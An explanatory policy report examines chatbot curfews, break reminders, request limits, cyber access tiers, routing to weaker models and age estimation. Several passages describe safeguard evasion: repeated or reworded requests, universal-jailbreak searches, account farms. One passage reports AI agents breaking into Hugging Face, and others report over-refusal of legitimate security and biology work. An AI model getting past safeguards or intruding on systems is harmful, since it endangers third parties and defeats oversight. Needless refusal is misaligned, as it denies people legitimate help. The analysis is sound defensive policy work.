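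From November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games, mainly those on computers, between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) used a national survey of adolescents to evaluate this curfew in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*. They concluded that its effect on internet use in the targeted age group was too small to matter in practice. Meanwhile, mobile games, which the curfew largely left out, became far more popular. The government announced in 2021 that it would abolish the curfew and did so in January 2022, but it kept a separate scheme under which parents or children can ask for limits at hours they choose.

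### A prompt that teenagers could pass

In 2023 TikTok gave accounts belonging to under-18s a default limit of 60 minutes a day. Teenagers who reached it could enter a passcode and keep watching, so it worked more like a reminder than an enforced limit.

TikTok's test results became public through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. Drawing on poorly redacted court documents, NPR (2024) reported in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* that average use among teenagers had fallen from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, a 1.4% reduction that left the average at nearly twice the nominal limit. According to the same documents, TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. The company responded that the complaint quoted its documents misleadingly and out of context.

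The figure comes from one side's filing in a lawsuit, which does not give enough detail to judge how TikTok ran the test. Still, the test is the closest available parallel to a chatbot's break reminder, and it suggests that a company can interrupt users at a fixed point every day with little effect on how long they stay. The chatbot laws allow a longer wait before the interruption and do not even require a passcode.

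### Limits that people choose

Limits that people set for themselves have performed better. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. Some received an app that let them set daily limits for each of their other apps, but they did not have to set any and were not paid to cut down. Over 12 weeks, this group used the studied apps, mainly social media, browsers and YouTube, for 22 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a reduction of 16%.

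The limits were harder to ignore than TikTok's prompt. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, and many participants either had to wait some minutes for extra time or could not get any. Someone could therefore decide in advance how much to scroll, and would find it difficult to reverse that decision on impulse.

The experiment also tested a payment for using the apps less. While the payment lasted, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after it ended, use was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that part of heavy use is habit. If chatbot use forms habits in the same way, a temporary limit could still reduce use after it ends. Zhao and colleagues found only partial support for this. Two weeks after the ban on AI, participants in the two-week group reported using it less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records some participants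 shared showed no significant difference.

Chosen limits may work better than imposed ones because people who set a limit already want to use the product less. The limit can help them stick to that when they are tempted, even if they could easily get around it. People under an imposed limit may not share its aim, which gives them more reason to look for another game, app or account. An imposed limit therefore needs reliable identification and wide coverage.

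These studies are only loosely comparable, though. Allcott and colleagues studied American adults who volunteered for an experiment about phone use, while the gaming rules applied to all minors in a country. The outcomes also differed, and average minutes can fall without any change in the number of extremely heavy users. An optional limit also does nothing for people who never set one, who may include those most attached to a chatbot.

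Parental limits fall between voluntary and imposed ones, because the parent chooses them and the teenager may object. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers against regulating time limits and favours limits that parents control, because families' needs differ. The CHATBOT Act, a bill that US senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits. Parents know things that a provider does not, such as whether their child is revising or has stopped sleeping. But this approach protects only children whose parents use the controls, and Allcott and colleagues' results for adults limiting themselves provide little evidence of how teenagers respond.

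Designers could also make reminders harder to pass without blocking anyone. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, report that time limits, lockouts and similar obstacles in other apps have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but have often annoyed users. They tested six obstacles within chatbot conversations on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One hid each reply again after 15 seconds. All six increased people's workload and the time they took, and people changed how they worked to suit the constraints. People might adapt to time limits in the same way, since an obstacle can slow a task without making anyone want to stop. Chen and Gero did not set out to reduce chatbot use, and they rejected longer lockouts because these seemed punitive in a chat of short exchanges.

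### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

New York's notice has a different purpose from a time limit. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker who backed the requirement, accepted that users know they are talking to an AI. But he argued that they start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" of becoming attached (Gothamist, *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*).

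Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that these notices could hurt the people lawmakers most want to protect. Someone who seeks out a companion chatbot already knows it isn't human. If they are isolated and the chatbot is their main source of support, being reminded of this could make them feel more alone.

Research on users supports the first part of this argument. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people attached emotional importance to these conversations despite knowing that they were artificial. One user wrote that "sometimes this is the only place where it feels like someone is there". A pop-up contradicting that feeling could plausibly hurt, particularly in the middle of a conversation about suicide. This is evidence of how people feel about chatbots, but it does not show that reminders have made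 anyone worse off.

The reply is that people can know a fact without keeping it in mind. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, and those who thought it shared their emotions were also more dependent. If those impressions contribute to dependence, weakening them could reduce it. But the researchers did not randomise these impressions either, and people may come to see a chatbot as a friend because they already depend on it.

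Both sides could be right about different users. A notice might make little difference to someone asking for recipes, help someone gradually becoming attached, and upset someone who has nobody else to talk to. Timing probably matters too. New York's notice at the start of a conversation is unlikely to interrupt a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, but one that appears after exactly three hours might. A provider could reduce that risk by delaying the notice until the crisis has passed, but the three-hour maximum between notices in California and New York allows little delay unless the provider routinely shows them sooner.

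A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning users to see a break reminder, a notice that the chatbot is not human, both or neither, and then measuring distress and contact with other people as well as time spent on the chatbot. California's law combines the two messages in one notice, so if minors there start using companion chatbots less, it will be hard to tell whether the suggestion to take a break helped them or the reminder that the chatbot is not human put them off.

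## Limits on the number of requests

A request limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given period. Request limits mostly address people who use a model to harm others, often through software that sends requests automatically, while session caps and time limits mostly address harm to the person chatting.

### The token bucket

The token bucket algorithm is a common way to enforce a request limit. Anthropic uses it for the API limits described in *Rate limits*, and *REL05-BP02 Throttle requests*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends it for online services in general.

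The server keeps a count of tokens, called a "bucket", for each account. These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text a model reads, which are also called tokens. Each request uses one token, and the server adds new ones at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request with an error, usually code 429 ("Too Many Requests"), and the model never receives it.

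Suppose a bucket holds 10 tokens and gains one every three minutes, or 20 an hour. It is full at 9:00, when a program starts sending requests:

| Time | Tokens available | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 9:02 | ⅔ | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⅔ |
| 9:03 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9:15 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10:00 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

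Between 9:15 and 10:00 the refill would have supplied 15 tokens, but the bucket has room for only 10. In general, an account that starts with a full bucket of size B and a refill rate of r per hour can make at most B + rt requests in t hours. Here that is 30 in the first hour and 490 in the first day. The bucket size limits short bursts, while the refill rate mostly determines how many requests the account can make over longer periods.

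In the plain version, refused requests don't count towards the limit, but under the rules in OpenAI's *Rate limits* they do, so a program gains nothing by resending them continuously. Enforcement can be approximate, and AWS describes the limits on its API service as targets rather than guaranteed ceilings. Approximate limits are good enough for keeping servers running, but less suited to preventing one more attempt at something dangerous.

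### Limits set for capacity

Most published limits seem designed mainly to manage cost and computing capacity. AWS's guide recommends limits to stop traffic surges from exhausting a service's resources. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage load. But its example of abuse is flooding the API to overload it, which threatens the service rather than people who might be harmed by a model's replies. Anthropic also cites misuse and capacity as reasons for its limits.

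The size of the limits suggests that they are meant to manage capacity. An OpenAI customer who has bought $5 of credit can send 5,000 requests a minute to the company's Astra model, and the allowance rises automatically to 15,000 once purchases reach $500. Anthropic's standard limits start at 1,000 requests a minute for some models and 4,000 for others. Anthropic also limits the amount of text, which can be the tighter restriction. On the lowest standard tier, the Claude Fable 5 models can produce 100,000 tokens a minute, enough for 200 replies of 500 tokens each, which is still 12,000 replies an hour.

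Anthropic's limits on new customers are closer to a safety measure. The company says it may start them below the standard limits to help prevent fraud and abuse, and it raises their limits as they build up a history of use. Neither company's documentation includes evidence that its limits reduce misuse.

A provider should be able to raise a capacity limit whenever it gets more hardware, but it should raise a safety limit only when the risk has fallen or something else controls it. If one limit serves both purposes, the provider can remove a protection without deciding to, simply by raising the limit after a data centre upgrade.

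### Repeated attempts

One safety argument for request limits is that a model that almost always refuses a harmful request may still comply occasionally. The earlier formula for harmful replies over the turns of a session works for repeated tries too. With the same probability p on each of k independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try has a probability p = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 2.5% after 50 tries, 22% after 500 and 92% after 5,000. When this chance is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of tries, so a limit ten times lower makes success nearly ten times less likely. The same reduction achieves little when success is almost certain. For instance, cutting 50,000 tries to 5,000 lowers the chance from nearly 100% to 92%.

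In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how repeating a request raises the chance of a harmful reply from five open-weight models. They sent each model 313 plainly harmful requests, 10,000 times each, and used another model to judge the replies. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

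These results depend on a very accurate judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, those errors alone would make 63% of the requests appear to succeed eventually. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same and that tries are independent. This is reasonable for someone who sends identical text to the same model in fresh sessions, but poor across different requests, because some may never work. Suppose nine requests in ten have no chance of success and the tenth has a probability of 0.005 per try. The average is still 0.0005, but someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 5,000 times has a 10% chance of success, not the 92% that the formula gives.

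The formula can also underestimate the risk. People can change their requests after a refusal, and Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Someone who happens on a wording with a 5% chance of success will need about 20 tries on average rather than 2,000.

A provider could try to estimate these rare successes in advance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest probabilities of a harmful response in a set of queries grow predictably with the size of the set. The researchers used this pattern to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. In principle, a provider could use such forecasts to choose a limit.

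But an hourly limit only delays the 5,000th try. At 20 requests an hour, someone would reach it in a little over ten days, unless the provider noticed and closed the account first.

### Time to detect misuse

The other safety argument is that a lower limit reduces how much someone can do before the provider catches them:

output before discovery = rate × detection delay

If discovery takes 48 hours, an account sending 200 requests an hour gets 9,600 replies, while one sending 20 an hour gets 960. (A full bucket at the start would add a few more.) By the previous formula, again with p = 0.0005, the lower rate reduces the chance of at least one harmful output before discovery from 99% to 38%.

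Actual delays can be much longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks to break into other organisations. At 200 requests an hour, three weeks allows about 100,000 requests. Finding such a key within 48 hours would cut that total by a factor of ten, as much as lowering the limit from 200 to 20 would, without slowing down any legitimate customer.

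Lower limits can also make misuse harder to notice, because heavy traffic is a warning sign. If a detection system raises an alarm only after 9,600 suspicious requests, an account limited to 20 an hour will run for 20 days before it is caught, instead of two days at 200 an hour, and will make the same number of requests. The calculation above therefore holds only if detection takes the same amount of time at the lower rate.

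Current request limits are probably too high to restrain even some very large operations. Anthropic reports that a company running fake dating profiles used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, spread over many accounts. That averages about 117 a minute in total, roughly an eighth of the lowest standard request limit Anthropic publishes for a single customer.

### Many accounts

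A per-account limit holds a person to that limit only if they have one account. Someone with n accounts can make n times as many requests, so a person with ten accounts can undo a tenfold reduction in the limit.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an idea of how many accounts a determined organisation can obtain. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of covertly copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account over the entire campaigns, which one account could send in about 40 seconds at 1,000 requests a minute.

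The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. These figures rest on Anthropic's own attribution, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

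Anthropic's later figures are larger. In June 2026, Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reported that the company had told US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. By September, according to ThePrint, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Some of the growth could reflect better detection.

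At that peak, each account sent at most about 860 requests a day, or 36 an hour. A strict limit of 20 an hour would have cut the daily total to about 1.7 million if the number of accounts had stayed the same. But about 6,250 accounts could have restored the original total under that limit, far fewer than the 25,000 in the June letter.

A per-account limit can make large-scale misuse harder because it requires opening and maintaining more accounts. How much harder depends on how difficult accounts are to get, which is one reason providers combine limits with identity checks. A provider can also apply a limit to a group of accounts that appear to be connected, but it has to find the connection first.

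### The burden on automated and research use

A limit low enough to hinder misuse would also stop much legitimate work. OpenAI sets limits for each organisation and project, not for each person, so all users of an application share one allowance. If 500 hospital employees each asked one question an hour through the same account, they would make 500 requests an hour, 25 times as many as a limit of 20 would allow.

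Safety research can need even more requests. Angell and colleagues' main experiment required 3.13 million replies from each model, or 15.65 million in total, which is almost as many as Anthropic counted in all three distillation campaigns. The models were open-weight, so no provider's limit applied. Running the same test on one hosted model would take almost 18 years at 20 requests an hour, or a little over two days at 1,000 a minute.

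They also developed a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires altering the model's internal calculations, which outsiders generally can't do with a hosted model. A strict limit would therefore most hinder independent researchers trying to measure the rare failures that partly justify the limit.

Exemptions can ease this, but the provider then has to decide who deserves one. Application developers could instead set some limits for each of their users. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to do this, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the limit. These developers can often tell their users apart when OpenAI sees only the combined traffic.

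### Limits triggered by suspicious behaviour

A provider can reserve low request limits for accounts that look suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes detection systems that match the response to the severity of the threat, from blocking a reply or ending a session to human review and, in severe cases, a report to the police. A temporary request limit would be an intermediate response, slowing an account while someone investigates. O'Brien and colleagues suggest triggering restrictions automatically where a failure could develop quickly, and leaving cases that need careful thought to people.

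The first response to a flagged account should be mild, because most flagged accounts may belong to innocent customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people misusing it. A detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 misusers and 9,990 innocent customers, so about 92% of the flagged accounts will be innocent. Banning them all would be hard to defend. Cutting their limit from 200 requests an hour to 20 during a 48-hour review would delay the innocent customers somewhat, while the other 989,010 legitimate customers would notice nothing. The 100 misusers the detector missed would also keep their full limit.

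The detector has to check more than individual messages, though. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some detection systems can miss harmful activity that people spread over several accounts. In the distillation campaigns, a typical request looked harmless on its own, and the pattern became clear only when Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The fake dating profiles were even harder to recognise from their content, because their instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

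## Access tiers, identity checks and age estimation

When a request does not reveal what its sender intends, a provider can base its decision on who the sender is. An access tier is a class of users who get more or fewer of a system's capabilities than others. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest cybersecurity capabilities to certain access tiers, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or to exploit them.

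### How a tier works

To run a tier, a provider sorts users into classes, decides what each class may do, applies that decision to every request, and reviews who still qualifies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme with three tiers for security professionals:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
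| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, development of exploits (working attacks on a known flaw) | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

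Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, and for the higher tiers they must also show that they do this kind of work. For example, a small testing firm with no industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.

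For approved users, Anthropic then relaxes its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic generally requires approved users to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time.

The person who passed the check may not be the one using the account a month later. An attacker who steals a verified account gets its capabilities without being vetted, so both companies attach security conditions to membership. In Defense Access, API keys must currently expire within seven days, and Anthropic will ban them from 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would have cut off the attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks, unless they could also steal its replacements.

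### Tiers at launch and tiers added later

A provider can create tiers when it launches a model or add them to a service that people already use. If it creates them at launch, nobody loses a capability they relied on, and the provider can begin with a few organisations it knows and admit others gradually. A mistake in sorting users then usually means that a legitimate user has to wait for access.

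Adding a tier after release means sorting existing users and restricting what some of them can do. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belonged to minors. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new estimate can move an account into the teen version even if its owner had been using the adult one. A mistaken move disrupts how that person already uses ChatGPT. However, a provider that adds a tier later can compare harm before and after, which is impossible if the model was restricted from its first day.

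### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview from the start. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead offers the model for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before other models with similar abilities became widely available.

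In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the group, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic said the partners had by then found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising organisations by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but it favours large institutions. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

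Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by an independent research group, treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

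The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. More clearly, it generally raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were not just hype, and that if they were widely released, defenders would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

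*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a significant improvement, this time on multi-step simulated attacks.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, other developers following the trend would have matched Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation around November 2026. Restricting one company's model therefore gave defenders a head start of some months, possibly fewer than seven. In early August OpenAI announced that it was delaying its Astra model because the model had reached "critical" hacking abilities in testing, although OpenAI's scale is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's index.

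### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and added higher tiers in April. At the time, OpenAI was trying to make its tools broadly available to defenders, while Anthropic admitted only about 40 organisations.

Individuals and organisations can both apply for OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. The company considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to the most permissive model. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

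OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three access levels that existed in May. In its example, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw to check that a repair works. The default model refuses and offers safer help. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and tests it on a practice server, but refuses to run it against a live system. For that, the user needs GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stricter checks.

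In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each arrangement completed a set of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
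| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around the model, yet on these requests it made almost no difference. The refusals came from the model's own training, so OpenAI had to train a different model to reduce them. Strictly speaking, then, Red is more than a usage restriction, because its members get another model. (Blue may still help a lot with everyday defensive work such as analysing malware, which this test did not cover.)

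Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on whether the sender is an authorised tester or a criminal. The test requests had no real senders, so the 1.5% is not a rate of wrongful refusals either. The 57.3% is more informative, since only vetted users could reach GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had complained of the model's persistent refusals.

Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, at the time of the warning, the company was still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but an honest customer's agent could do similar damage without anyone asking it to. To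 reduce this risk, OpenAI relies on other precautions, such as isolating the agent and reviewing its riskier actions before it carries them out.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese application form, states that the company expects the extra checks, combined with other safeguards, to reduce the risk of harm substantially but not to prevent all misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supports its programme with a comparison of misuse among vetted and unvetted users, so the expected reduction has not been publicly tested.

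### Routing requests to a weaker model

A provider that detects a risky request can also pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose this for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model. Vetted cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, while everyone else got Fable 5 with classifiers in front of it. (A US export-control order took both models offline within days, and they returned in July.)

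When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argues that a reply from a capable older model is much better than a refusal. Routing on its own is a form of filtering because it depends on the request, but it becomes part of a tier system when the provider exempts some users from it.

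The company deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious and diverted most biology and chemistry requests. Silicon Canals reported that within a day of the launch, Fable 5 was sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and admitted that some of those requests were harmless. It did not report how many, but if few users intend harm, most of the diverted sessions could be false alarms. The average also doesn't show whether some groups of users are diverted far more often than others. If 3% of sessions came from biologists and chemists, the classifiers could divert all of those sessions and still trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

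Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and found none. However, the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such techniques out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch anyone using them at scale. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to help detect such use.

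### What vetting costs legitimate users

How much a tier inconveniences security researchers depends largely on how quickly they can get into it. One researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), reported that Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application to the Cyber Verification Program that afternoon. This was in the program's early weeks, when it had a single tier. Reviews for Red Team Access now take longer than the two-week target because of high demand, but applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

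Anthropic warns approved members that its models may still refuse work their tier allows, and OpenAI tells its members to contact support if a clearly defensive request fails. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models, but it gave no figure.

Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, so an independent researcher whose work requires developing exploits can't, however good their record. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company also considers the legal environment an organisation operates in and whether somebody could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For the top tier, it reviews every organisation together with the US government. These criteria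 may well reduce the risk of misuse, but they also make a hospital's or power company's access to the best defensive tools depend partly on where it is.

### Ways to establish a user's age

A provider can restrict particular people only if it can recognise them. A request limit is weak if one person can hold hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and a curfew for minors requires the provider to know who is a minor. Age is the hardest case, because a consumer service has to establish it for every user, and most users have never given the provider any evidence of their age.

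The simplest way to check users' ages is to ask them. This reveals little about the user, but children often lie. A document check is more accurate, but it links a person's legal identity to their account, and some adults have no government ID.

Age estimation, which falls between the two, can use a person's face or behaviour. OpenAI's system uses signals such as how long an account has existed and the times of day when its owner is active, according to Ambrose. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. In some places the law requires an age check anyway, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* describes the arrangements for Italy.

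A chatbot can also use the conversation as evidence of a user's age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether five popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity) could recognise children under 13, whom their providers' policies generally exclude. The researchers ran 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026, using messages they had written in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with suitable spelling mistakes. Some messages gave the child's age or school year, while others only hinted at it through a maths problem or a favourite television programme. The researchers then asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was.

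The chatbots estimated the user's age correctly 93% to 99% of the time when given explicit statements. With hints alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the number of hints increased. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. Some insisted that the user was not a child while replying with emojis and slang.

So the providers had usable information and did not act on it, at least in these tests, but the researchers wrote the messages themselves, and real children may give fewer clues. Age estimation improves with longer conversations, so it can conflict with a session cap. A provider that clears the conversation every few turns keeps losing the clues unless it stores its estimate with the account.

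According to a figure Ambrose cites, face estimation by Yoti, a major supplier, correctly flags 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds. She doesn't say how many adults it wrongly flags, and a supplier can catch more teenagers by flagging anyone who looks younger than, say, 25. OpenAI's published explanations of its behavioural system include neither rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was classifying some adults as teenagers, but complaints alone don't establish how common this is.

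### Why a fairly accurate test restricts many adults

An age estimator's sensitivity is the share of minors it flags, and its specificity is the share of adults it does not flag. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and its estimator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

The estimator flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 900,000 adults, or 45,000 people. Adults make up a third of the 135,000 users it restricts because there are nine times as many adults as minors, even though the error rate for adults is half the rate for minors.

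The result therefore depends on who uses the service, and an estimator that works acceptably on a homework app could be a nuisance on a tool for accountants. If only 2% of users were minors, the same estimator would catch 18,000 of them and restrict 49,000 adults, so 73% of the people it flagged would be adults.

The provider can also move the threshold at which it treats someone as a minor. These are invented but plausible settings for the original million users:

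| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults' share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 70% | 99% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Strict | 98% | 85% | 2,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

The strict setting protects 8,000 more minors than the middle one but also restricts 90,000 more adults. It is much easier to defend if flagged users only see more break reminders, which most adults will hardly mind, than if they lose access to the service.

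### Appeals and privacy

Adults wrongly flagged as minors can appeal, usually by providing the evidence that age estimation was supposed to make unnecessary. In the middle setting, if 60% of the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults verify their age and all succeed, 27,000 will have handed over a selfie or an ID and 18,000 will still be using a version meant for teenagers. Some of those 18,000 may not care, and others may object to the check. TechRadar found users who considered it an invasion of their privacy. Minors can also pass the check on appeal. If 2% of the 90,000 flagged minors do so, 1,800 will regain adult access.

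Even so, estimating age first exposes far fewer people than checking everyone's documents. A universal document check would require evidence from all 900,000 adults, twenty times the 45,000 whom the estimator flags by mistake.

The evidence people submit to prove their age or identity can be stolen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes mandatory age verification partly for this reason. In a letter to a US Senate committee, EFF (2026) referred to a hack of an age-verification company and a data breach at the chat platform Discord. Estimating age from behaviour avoids collecting documents from most people, but it requires the provider to analyse everyone's activity, including that of adults it never flags.

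### The dispute over age checks

The case for age checks is that protections for minors do little if the provider doesn't know who the minors are. California's break reminders, for instance, apply only to users the company knows are under 18. Checks also benefit adults, because a provider that can't tell adults from minors has to apply the same rules to everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) gives this as one reason for its system, saying it lets the company "treat adults like adults".

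The legal definition of knowledge affects how much reason companies have to check users' ages. If a company is liable only when it actually knows a user's age, it has a reason not to find out, and *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* accuses the chatbot providers of "willful ignorance". Companies that can be liable without that knowledge have a reason to check too much. EFF expects them to demand IDs, which means collecting more information than necessary, or to estimate ages, which inevitably leads to mistakes.

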